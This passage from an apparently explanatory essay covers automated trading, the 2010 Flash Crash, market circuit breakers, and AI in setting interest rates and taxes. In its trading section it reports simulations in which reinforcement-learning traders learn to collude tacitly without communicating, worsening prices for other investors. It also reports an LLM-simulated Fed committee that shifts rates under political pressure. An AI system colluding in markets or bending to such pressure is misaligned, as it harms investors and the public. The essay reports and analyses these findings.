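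Finding a remedy would also be difficult. A ban on using competitors' prices would not have helped the bakeries' customers, because ignoring the competitor pushed prices up. A court could order the ferry companies to charge less, but it would then have to set the fares itself.

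## What does automated trading do to financial stability?

Trading software can move prices across a whole stock market within minutes, while the ferry companies' programs might take months to push fares up. That speed means trading software can threaten financial stability, which is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working after a shock. It is also why finance is one of the few fields where regulators require automatic stops.

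### Who, or what, is trading

An execution algorithm carries out a trade that somebody has already decided on. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, the algorithm splits the order into small pieces so that the sale moves the price less. High-frequency traders use very fast software to buy and sell all day while holding little at any one time. Machine-learning strategies choose trades from patterns in data, and some keep learning from their own results. An AI agent could read the news, pick a strategy and place the orders. A fund that uses an execution algorithm delegates only the timing of a trade, whereas an AI agent may also decide why to trade.

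The share of trading done by each of these is uncertain. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studied the E-mini, a futures contract used to bet on the S&P 500 index of American shares or insure against a fall in it. In early May 2010, about 15 high-frequency accounts, out of more than 15,000 accounts in total, made 34% of trading volume. The records identified the account behind each order but not the software, so the share traded by execution algorithms can't be calculated from them.

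American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, according to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). In slides for a 2023 talk, Dou and colleagues cited a 2017 estimate that hedge funds relying on algorithms did about 27% of share trading by investors, but many of those funds may have used fixed rules rather than algorithms that learn.

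The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members in early 2025 how they track AI. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), members define AI differently from one another, and fewer than half of those that replied collect data every year. Any single figure for how much trading is done by machine-learning strategies or AI agents is therefore hard to trust.

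Automated trading can also make markets more liquid, meaning that people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, but a high-frequency trader can buy from a seller and sell to a buyer shortly afterwards. Suppose competition between such traders narrows the gap between the buying and selling price of a share from 10 cents to 1 cent. The gap then costs someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them 10 euros instead of 100. In a consultation published in the Federal Register (2013), the American futures regulator, the CFTC, also credited automation with a wider range of strategies and more precise trading.

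### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The CFTC and the SEC, which regulates the stock market, published their account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 were. This makes sense as long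 as heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but volume also rises in a panic, so the algorithm could sell fastest when the market was least able to absorb the sales.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts.

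By then the intermediaries could absorb little more selling. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, large investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Shortly before 2:45:28, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further.

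Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders bought and sold far more contracts than usual that day, although people often describe the crash as fast traders switching off their machines and leaving. Their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled. They wouldn't hold many of the contracts they traded, however. At 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the selling algorithm alone could have used them up in under 25 seconds.

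At that moment, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. When trading restarted at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the end of its selling doesn't explain the recovery.

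The disruption was worse for individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these were orders from ordinary investors, including stop orders that the falling prices had triggered. By 3:08, the E-mini and most shares were back near their earlier prices. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, credits its trading pause for the E-mini's recovery and points out that the stock market had no such mechanism. The company has an interest in making this claim, but the contrast between the two markets supports it.

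### What caused it

The regulators' account starts with the big sale. Kirilenko and colleagues give a similar account, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the regulators relied partly on an early version of their study.

Trading software can make a crash worse even when it behaves as it does on a normal day. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on 6 May and the three days before. Market makers behaved differently during the crash, but high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern of buying as prices rose and selling as they fell. In a 2014 version of the study, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by completing their trades before slower participants.

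The data company Nanex disputed the fund company's role, arguing that the seller's algorithm only waited for buyers and never sent orders that would execute immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have kept away traders who normally buy in one market and sell in the other. Years later, American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but how much it contributed to the crash is still disputed.

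These explanations are compatible. A big sale could have started the fall, and fast traders, fake orders and a broken link between markets could all have made it worse.

### How sensible programs fail together

The fund company's algorithm followed its users' instructions, and it is sensible for high-frequency traders to limit how much they hold, but the combination caused trouble.

Many funds sell when prices fall, for instance to limit losses or repay a lender. Suppose bad news lowers a share index by 2%, and each 1% fall makes funds sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. The initial 2% fall causes a 1% fall, which causes a 0.5% fall, and so on, for a total of about 4%. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of k%, the total is 2%/(1 − k).

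| Further fall caused by each 1% (k) | Total fall after bad news worth 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.8% | 10% |
| 0.9% | 20% |
| 1% or more | No limit until other buyers step in |

When funds use similar models, k rises. If half the funds sell after a price fall and the other half buy, their trades partly cancel out. If the buyers switch to the sellers' model, k rises even though no fund has become more reckless by its own standards. The FSB worries about this because many institutions may come to rely on a few pre-trained models and the same data sources.

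Automated selling can happen too fast for people to interrupt it. If k is 0.8 and each round of selling takes one second, almost nine tenths of the fall happens within ten seconds. An investor who knew that the companies in the index were as profitable as before might buy, which could help stop the fall, but by the time she found out why prices had dropped, most of the fall would be over.

Traders who take advice from the same language model could also start to act alike. The FSB cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages are associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough traders use ChatGPT for an outage to affect the market, though it doesn't show that they buy and sell the same things.

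Economists call it herding when traders copy each other even though their own information points the other way. A language model might herd during a panic, or it might buy what frightened people are selling. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set shop prices, the prices depended heavily on how they worded its instructions. If trading is similar, a model told to avoid losses might sell into a crash, while the same model told to buy assets priced below their long-run value might soften it. If one supplier gave a thousand funds the same cautious instructions, those instructions could then do more damage than the choice of model.

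### AI traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also harm a market without causing a crash. Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which adds noise, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders.

A speculator who trades heavily on good information moves the price and reduces her own profit. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at 100 euros is worth 112, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by 1 euro.

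| Shares each one buys | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | 108 | 16,000 euros each |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 106 | 18,000 euros each |
| 4,000 and 3,000 | 107 | 20,000 and 15,000 euros |

Both do better if they hold back, but each is tempted to buy more, as the ferry companies were tempted to undercut each other. Holding back also leaves the price at 106 instead of 108, further from the true value. Anyone else who sells the share gets less for it, and anyone who judges the company by its share price is more mistaken.

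Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs like Calvano's. Without communicating, these programs also learned to hold back, in one of two ways.

When there was little noise, the last price showed whether somebody had traded heavily. The programs held back as long as prices moved moderately, and traded heavily for a while after a big move. This worked like a threat of punishment, and the researchers call it collusion through "artificial intelligence".

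When there was a lot of noise, prices revealed too little for this, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that trades heavily and has bad luck loses a lot, lowers its estimate of how well heavy trading works and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. If it has good luck instead, it keeps trading heavily until ordinary results correct the estimate. The researchers call this route to holding back "artificial stupidity".

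Trading programs can collude by punishing each other or through faulty learning, depending on the market, so both explanations in the dispute over pricing programs could be right. A remedy is harder to find because less noise weakened the collusion that came from faulty learning but strengthened the kind that relied on punishment. More collusion of either kind meant less liquidity and less accurate prices. A less liquid market is also less able to absorb a sale like the one in 2010.

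Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so the word makes no sense without agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and probably about antitrust law. But other investors get the same bad price whatever the behaviour is called. The bigger weakness is that the result comes from a simulation, where the speculators knew the exact value of an asset that expired at the end of each round. Real traders disagree about what a share is worth, and many of them compete at once, which matters because even in the simulation there was less collusion when there were more speculators.

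### What the authorities make of AI

The FSB expects AI to make finance more efficient, help firms comply with regulations and improve the detection of fraud. Its list of dangers includes reliance on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and models that nobody properly understands or supervises. It also warns that more autonomous models could make markets move together more, because fewer people would intervene.

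So far, this is mostly a warning about the future. In October 2025, the FSB saw little empirical evidence that AI had affected markets by making firms trade alike, but regulators were poorly placed to detect such an effect. The FSB received 28 replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and only a few respondents collected data on this danger. Direct measures, such as stress tests of how AI models interact, did not exist yet. In a presentation the following month, Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, described AI adoption as "not yet transformational" and said that existing rules covered many of the vulnerabilities.

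The Bank of England and Britain's conduct regulator jointly survey financial firms, whose answers, if honest, can show what AI they use today. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee argued that monitoring must be flexible and forward-looking. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) held confidential talks with market participants and AI suppliers. It also counted patents for AI in algorithmic trading, which show what firms might use later. Neither the survey nor the patents can show whether two funds' models would sell at the same moment.

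In June 2026, the FSB asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI (FSB 2026). The practices cover governance and each stage of developing and using a model. They are meant for individual firms and their boards, and the FSB cannot make them binding. Good governance would reduce mistakes within a firm, but the fund company in 2010 could have followed every procedure and still sold into a market without buyers.

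Several authorities told the FSB that they prefer technology-neutral rules, which apply whether or not a firm uses AI. This seems right for stopping a crash. The exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini because of what was about to happen to the price, and would have done so whether the sellers were people, simple programs or AI agents.

### Three ways to stop a trading program

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the exchange, for example because it is far too large. American brokers have had to apply such limits since 2011. A kill switch cancels all of one firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. The European Union has required firms that trade with algorithms to have one since 2018. A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

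Market-wide circuit breakers and firm-level controls guard against different failures. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A market-wide circuit breaker was no help because the market as a whole did not crash. A firm-wide limit or a kill switch could have stopped the losses much sooner. American rules already required limits, and the SEC later fined Knight for having inadequate ones.

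Limits on single orders might have had no effect on the Flash Crash, because the fund company's algorithm sold in small pieces. Advisers to the CFTC and the SEC wanted firms to show that they had considered how an algorithm would behave in very volatile markets, FOW reported. To meet that requirement, someone would have had to consider how a program that sells 9% of the volume behaves when volume doubles.

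Circuit breakers can also backfire, because people who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% move in the market index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. It closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended it that week. The narrow gap between the two limits probably made the selling worse, since investors had good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended, before the market closed for the day.

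### Could slower decisions have automatic stops?

In finance, an exchange receives every order and can stop all trading by pausing one system. Anyone watching prices can see within seconds that something may be wrong. A short pause costs investors little, and exchanges can cancel the most extreme trades afterwards. After the crash, an official at the CFTC called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would allow time to restore order in the markets. Large investors and the exchanges also had money at stake, which must have made it easier to agree on automatic stops than if only poor people had lost money.

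A benefits office could easily copy the pre-trade limit, for instance by requiring a caseworker to approve any demand above 1,000 euros. It could also add a circuit breaker that trips when the number of demands rises sharply. A breaker set at twice the usual pace would have tripped as soon as Robodebt began sending notices in bulk. But ministers wanted the increase, and the department that sent the notices would also have controlled the breaker. An exchange can halt a seller because it is separate from the seller, so a benefits office would need an outside body, such as an auditor or an ombudsman, to set the limit and decide when the system could restart.

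The breaker would also have to stop refusals and debt notices while letting payments continue, because a family can't wait three months for its rent money the way investors can wait 15 minutes to trade.

Pricing software has no equivalent of the exchange either, because each landlord or shop sets its own prices. A public authority could collect those prices and set a limit, but the limit would catch only sudden changes. If software raised rents by 0.5% a month, no single increase would look alarming, but rents would be 35% higher after five years. To tell whether the software caused the increase, the authority would have to estimate what rents would have been without it, which could take as long as an antitrust case.

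## Could an algorithm set taxes or interest rates well?

Interest rates change slowly compared with share prices. A central bank usually reviews its rate every six or eight weeks, so people have time to check what an algorithm recommends. They have also had a formula to check it against since 1993, when the economist John Taylor noticed that a simple equation roughly described what the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had done between 1987 and 1992. In symbols, the Taylor rule is

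R = r + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

R is the short-term interest rate that the central bank controls. The neutral real rate, r, is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Inflation is π and its target is π*. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its potential, the level it can sustain with its workers and machines fully employed.

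If the neutral real rate is 2%, inflation is 4%, the target is 2% and output is 1% above potential, the Taylor rule sets the interest rate at 2 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 7.5%. Every extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate. Borrowing therefore gets more expensive even after allowing for inflation, so people spend less and prices rise more slowly.

### Why central banks don't obey the formula

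The Fed's staff regularly report what several such rules recommend to the committee that sets the rate. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* compares five. Four of them give these answers for the economy above, if last quarter's rate was 4% and output grew by 2% over the past year:

| Rule | How it works | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | As above | 7.5% |
| Balanced-approach | Gives the output gap twice the weight | 8.0% |
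| Inertial | Moves 15% of the way from last quarter's rate to the balanced-approach rate | 4.6% |
| First-difference | Adjusts last quarter's rate for inflation and growth | 4.4% |

The fifth rule differs from the balanced-approach rule only when interest rates have recently hit zero.

The highest and lowest answers are 3.6 points apart, so a government that wanted to follow a formula would first have to choose one. It would also need estimates of the neutral rate and potential output, which nobody can observe directly. If the neutral rate is really 1%, the Taylor rule gives 6.5%. The first-difference rule needs neither estimate, but research suggests that it usually makes employment and inflation less stable.

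Taylor wrote that following a rule mechanically "is not practical", because special circumstances will sometimes require a different rate. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* gives the financial crisis that began in 2007 as the clearest example. Most economic models at the time left out how much damage banks could do to the rest of the economy. By 2009, four of the five rules produced rates below zero, which the Fed considered impossible. The Taylor rule also did not cover the Fed's other big decision, how many bonds to buy.

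A rule that used forecasts would also repeat their errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule* points out that if the Fed went wrong because it failed to spot the housing bubble, a rule based on its forecasts would probably have gone wrong too. This is partly an argument for better forecasts, and central banks have started to use AI in forecasting.

### What central banks use AI for

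Central banks use AI mostly for work that comes before a decision. According to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, these banks use it to clean up statistics, analyse the economy, monitor payments and supervise commercial banks. In one project, a model sorts social media messages about prices by whether they suggest higher or lower inflation, and the daily balance gives an early measure of what people expect. In another, a model flags suspicious entries in a large data set, and experts check them and make corrections that improve the model.

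Parkiet's *AI może zmusić banki centralne do ponownego przemyślenia funkcjonowania gospodarki*, a Polish newspaper article, describes a blog post by four European Central Bank economists about a machine-learning model that has helped staff prepare interest rate decisions since late 2022. The model uses about 60 indicators, and staff update it several times a quarter. Twice in 2025, it indicated that underlying inflation could turn out higher than expected, and inflation later came in about 0.2 percentage points above the official forecast. This is useful, but two successes reported by the bank's own economists aren't enough to tell how often the model gives false alarms.

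A central bank can adopt AI without relying on it for anything important, for example by using a chatbot to summarise documents, so adoption can be widespread even if few banks use AI in their core operations. The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) puts adoption in its part of Asia at 89%. But finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that more than 60% of respondents to a survey by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks, said AI did not yet support their core operations. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports that most of the 31 central banks in a 2026 survey still used traditional models to analyse the economy, and that most economics departments had added machine learning or other AI.

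People still set the rate in all of these cases. The BIS expects staff to get AI assistants first, and AI agents to take over some narrowly defined tasks later.

### Committees made of chatbots

One way to automate interest rate decisions would be to imitate the people who make them now. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to simulate the Fed's rate-setting committee, the FOMC. They gave it the biography, speeches and known leanings of each of the twelve voting members, along with the economic data available at the time. Each simulated member recommends a rate. The members discuss the economy, then say which rate they favour, and the chair proposes one. If a majority votes against it, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

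Kazinnik and Sinclair tested this on 218 meetings between 2000 and June 2026. The simulated committee missed the actual rate by 8.3 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). But the researchers gave the simulation the true current rate before every meeting, and the Fed usually leaves the rate alone, so predicting no change every time misses by only 12.6 points. The 74 meetings at which the Fed changed the rate are a better test. In those, the simulation missed by 12.8 basis points and got the direction right 92% of the time, while a simple Taylor rule missed by 35.

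Memory probably explains little of the model's result, even though it could recall 97% of the decisions when the researchers asked for them directly. The model did almost as well at the 22 meetings held after its training data ended, and it did badly at famous emergency meetings whose outcomes it could recall.

Forecasting real meetings in advance has gone less well so far. In April 2026, the researchers recorded the software's forecasts of a rate cut that month and a rise in June, but the Fed did neither. They have since corrected the software, which now gets both meetings right, but that is easy once the answers are known. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, noted that an earlier draft was much less accurate in a test without the resetting. He added that the simulated members all read the same information, whereas real members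 may get their news from different places.

Papers on similar systems also report good results. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) claims 93.75% accuracy for 2023 and 2024. The Fed held 16 scheduled meetings in those years, so this would mean a single mistake, but 16 meetings are too few to tell a very good system from a fairly good one.

Even a perfect imitation would show only that AI can reproduce the Fed's decisions, which may not be the best ones. In 2022, the simulation favoured half-point rises at several meetings where the Fed chose three-quarter-point rises. The researchers count these as errors, but the test doesn't measure whether smaller rises would have been better for the country.

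Imitation can also copy weaknesses. In another experiment, a president publicly demanded a rate one point lower. The demand contained no economic news, yet the simulated committee lowered its rate by about a tenth of a point. It raised the rate by about as much when the president demanded a rise. Real officials might well react like this, which would make the simulation a good tool for studying them. It would be a bad property in a system that set the rate, because anyone with enough public influence could shift the rate a little at every meeting. *Synthetic FOMC* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), a set of slides about the project, presents the agents as tools for modelling policy, not as replacements for policymakers.

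### The AI Economist

The other approach is to give an algorithm a goal and let it search for the best policy. *The AI Economist* (2020), by researchers at Salesforce and Harvard, describes the best-known attempt. The researchers built a small simulated world in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Work tires them, and some are more skilled than others.

The workers and the planner are all programs that use reinforcement learning. Each worker learns how much work is worth the effort after tax. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares out the revenue, and its reward depends on how well the whole society does. If it taxes high incomes too heavily, skilled workers build fewer houses and revenue falls, so the planner learns to set a lower rate.

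This kind of training is unstable because the workers and the planner each keep changing while the other is learning. A worker who has just adapted to a 30% tax may find that it is now 50%, and the planner may be learning about the 50% rate from workers who haven't yet adjusted to it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers dealt with this by first training the workers under random taxes, so that they learned how to respond to almost any rate. The planner started learning only after that, and the researchers rewarded it for varying its taxes so that it didn't settle too early on one schedule.

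They compared the result with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which balances the revenue from a higher tax against the income that people stop earning or reporting because of it. For the highest incomes, the formula simplifies to

top tax rate = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a × e)

The term a describes how top incomes are spread out, e measures how strongly people's reported income responds to tax, and g is the value of one more dollar for a top earner compared with a dollar for the government to spend. With a at 1.5, e at 0.25 and g at zero, the best top rate is 73%. It falls to 57% if e doubles to 0.5, or if e stays at 0.25 and g rises to 0.5. Two economists could therefore recommend the same tax even though one expects top earners' reported income to respond more strongly and the other places more value on an extra dollar for them. Better data could show whether the first economist is right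 about e, but it couldn't settle the value of g.

*The AI Economist* (2021), a fuller account of the project, reports that in a very simple economy the planner found almost the same taxes as Saez's formula, a useful check that the method worked. In the more complicated world, the planner scored 16% higher than the alternatives, including Saez's formula, on equality multiplied by total production. It set a higher top rate and gave larger subsidies to people on low incomes. It still did well when some simulated workers learned to game the taxes.

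The advantage was smaller with human players. When people recruited online earned money under both systems, the AI's taxes scored about the same as Saez's on equality and production, but better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The 16% advantage is therefore a weak guide to what would happen in a real country, where people can also move abroad, hide income, or vote the government out.

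The score also reflects a judgment about how much equality matters relative to production. An economy that produces 100 with an equality of 0.5 scores 50, while one that produces 80 with an equality of 0.7 scores 56, so the planner would choose the second. A government that cared only about production would choose the first. Nothing the planner could learn about workers would settle which choice is right.

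Later work replaced the simple workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives up to a hundred simulated people different backgrounds based on American census data, while another language model proposes taxes. Researchers can therefore describe a worker in words instead of programming her preferences. But the workers' skills never change, and they adjust how much they work immediately, whereas a real nurse may need years of training before she can respond to a better wage. The simulation also draws characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so it can have the right numbers of pensioners and builders but too many pensioners who are builders. The paper describes the system as a place to test ideas long before anyone uses them.

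### Letting people vote on the rule

Somebody has to choose a planner's goal, and one option is to let the people affected vote. Koster and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a game about sharing money. Each player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows, and a rule determines how much each player gets back.

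For example, Ana has ten coins and contributes five, while three other players have two coins each and contribute everything. Together they put in 11 coins, which grow by 60% to 17.6. The researchers compared three traditional rules:

| Rule | Who gets what | Ana | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Everyone gets the same | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Payment depends on the number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
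| Liberal egalitarian | Payment depends on the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, people who contribute nothing get as much as everyone else, and contributions fell over time when real people played.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained simulated players to contribute and vote as people had done. An AI system then tried many rules on these players and learned which ones won votes. Finally, new groups of people played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, and a majority voted for the AI's. That rule made up for some of the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed only a small part of what they had.

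This is a better test than a score the researchers made up, because people experienced both rules before they chose. But winning votes is also only a proxy for fairness. In the example, the three poorer players can outvote Ana every time, so an AI that learns to win votes may learn to take as much from her as the others will accept. The method also depends on people being able to try each rule in a few minutes, and voters can't live under two tax systems for twenty years each before choosing between them.

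*LLM Economist* combines the two ideas by having its simulated people vote at intervals, which improved its results further. A language model cast those votes, so they can't replace asking the public.

### People change their behaviour when policy changes

Past data can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people form expectations about policy, so a pattern that held under one policy may disappear under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

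Suppose a country normally has 5% unemployment and everyone expects 2% inflation. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, because firms get higher prices for their goods before wages catch up. An algorithm trained on this country's history would find that unemployment was 4% whenever inflation was 4%, and might recommend keeping inflation there. This would work at first. But workers would soon expect 4% inflation and ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to 5% while inflation stayed at 4%.

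A more capable AI could reduce this problem by modelling how people form expectations, as the AI Economist did in a simple way by letting simulated workers adapt. It would still have to predict how real people would respond to a policy they had never experienced, and it could get this wrong even with perfect records of the past. It might, however, correct its mistakes faster than a committee would.

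Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had made a related observation in 1975, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control things. In the early 1980s, Britain's government tried to bring down inflation by limiting the growth of one measure of the money supply. The measure grew faster than planned while inflation fell, and the government eventually gave up the target. The government had chosen the measure because it seemed to move with inflation, but the connection was too weak to use for controlling inflation.

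Income tax can run into the same problem because it applies only to what the law defines as income. If an algorithm raises the tax on salaries, a company can give its manager a flat and a car instead. A better algorithm could spot this sooner and count the flat as income. But the manager can use AI too, and she needs only one gap that the government's software has missed. More capable AI on both sides could therefore leave tax collectors no better off than they are now.

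### When does retraining settle down?

In performative prediction, one version of this problem, people respond to a model's predictions. Each time they do, the model's owner may retrain it on the new data, which prompts another response. *Performative Prediction* (2020) establishes when this process reaches a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model.

A ministry might publish a forecast of next year's inflation that companies use to set wages and prices. Suppose inflation is then 2% plus half the forecast. If the ministry forecasts 2%, inflation is 3%. If it then forecasts 3%, inflation is 3.5%, and after a few more years both numbers are close to 4%. If companies respond more strongly, so that inflation is 2% plus 1.1 times the forecast, the forecasts go from 2% to 4.2% to 6.6% and keep rising.

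*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the general condition as

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data moves when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum sharpness with which the model's error curves upward as its settings move away from the best ones. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With the usual squared error, γ and β are equal in the ministry's case, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Retraining therefore settles when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.1.

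The condition is easier to meet if some of the data doesn't respond to the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the factor then shrinks in proportion. If long contracts fix a fifth of all wages and prices regardless of the ministry's forecast, the factor falls from 1.1 to 0.88 and the process settles.

The original guarantee also requires the error to have a single low point and to rise steeply enough on every side, which is generally untrue of the neural networks behind modern AI. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) found that retraining can settle without this requirement, but only under a different assumption about how the data responds. A government would have to measure how strongly people respond before it could rely on either result. That response could also change, for example if more companies started reading the forecast.

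A stable point isn't necessarily a good one. In the first case above, the ministry ends up forecasting 4% inflation every year and is right every year. A minister who judged the model by its accuracy would be satisfied, even if the target was 2% and the forecast itself was keeping inflation above it.

### What a computer can't look up

Friedrich Hayek raised a deeper objection during the socialist calculation debate, long before anyone had the computers to test it. The debate followed Ludwig von Mises's 1920 argument that a socialist government couldn't plan an economy sensibly, because without markets for machines and materials it would have no prices to compare their uses. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when goods piled up, much as a market does.

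Hayek answered that nobody has the information such a board would need. It is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is about particular places and moments, such as which lorry is coming back half empty. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a factory manager a thousand miles away uses less tin without knowing why.

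In the 1960s, Lange returned to the debate with an essay, "The Computer and the Market". He wrote that a computer could now solve all the equations in less than a second, and he called the market an old-fashioned calculating device. Today's AI strengthens his reply because it can read invoices, messages and satellite images as well as tables of numbers. The BIS mentions central banks using online job advertisements to follow wages and night-time lights to estimate economic activity. Hayek thought no central office could gather this kind of local knowledge.

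But Hayek also argued that some knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. A baker whose oven is empty every Tuesday afternoon might not know what she would charge for its use, so she couldn't tell a planner who asked. She finds out when she refuses a pizza maker's offer of 40 euros and then accepts 60. No computer could have looked up that price beforehand, although a very good one might have guessed it. People also have reasons to lie to a planner. A factory that wants more steel will exaggerate how much it needs if the steel is free.

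Hayek's argument is much stronger against planning a whole economy than against letting an algorithm set a tax or an interest rate. A central bank sets one important price and leaves buyers and sellers to negotiate the others, all of which its algorithm can use. His argument still applies to the neutral rate, which nobody can observe because it depends on what millions of people would do if borrowing were cheaper or more expensive. An AI could estimate that rate better than today's economists, but it would have to keep testing its estimate against what people did.

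### Who chooses the weights?

More capable AI could help somewhat with all of these obstacles, since they concern the effects of government policy. It couldn't work out in the same way how much unemployment a country should accept to bring inflation down. Eli Remolona, governor of the Philippine central bank, made this distinction in July 2026, when he said that "deciding where we want to go or what outcomes we value most" remained a human responsibility, according to SunStar's *BSP* (2026).

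An algorithm can't avoid the question, however, because it needs a number to minimise or maximise. Economists often score interest-rate policies by a loss, where lower is better:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (unemployment − 5)²

This assumes an inflation target of 2% and a normal unemployment rate of 5%. The weight λ sets how much unemployment counts compared with inflation. Now let a perfect model predict what two plans would do in a country with 30 million workers:

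| | Raise rates quickly | Raise rates slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2.5% | 4% |
| Unemployment | 8% | 5.5% |
| Loss if λ is 0.40 | 3.85 | 4.10 |
| Loss if λ is 0.45 | 4.30 | 4.11 |

Changing the weight from 0.40 to 0.45 makes the algorithm raise rates slowly instead of quickly, which keeps 750,000 more people in work and leaves inflation 1.5 percentage points higher. A minister who announced the same decision in a speech would have to explain it to savers and to the people about to lose their jobs, but the weight looks like a technical setting, as the cut-off in a fraud model does.

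The Taylor rule contains the same kind of choice. If inflation is 4% and output is 2% below potential, the rule gives an interest rate of 6%, but the balanced-approach rule gives 5% because it gives more weight to output. The Atlanta Fed's *Taylor Rule Utility* lets anyone customise the rule online and see how the recommended rate changes. Congress has told the Fed to aim for maximum employment and stable prices but left it to judge what to do when the two conflict.

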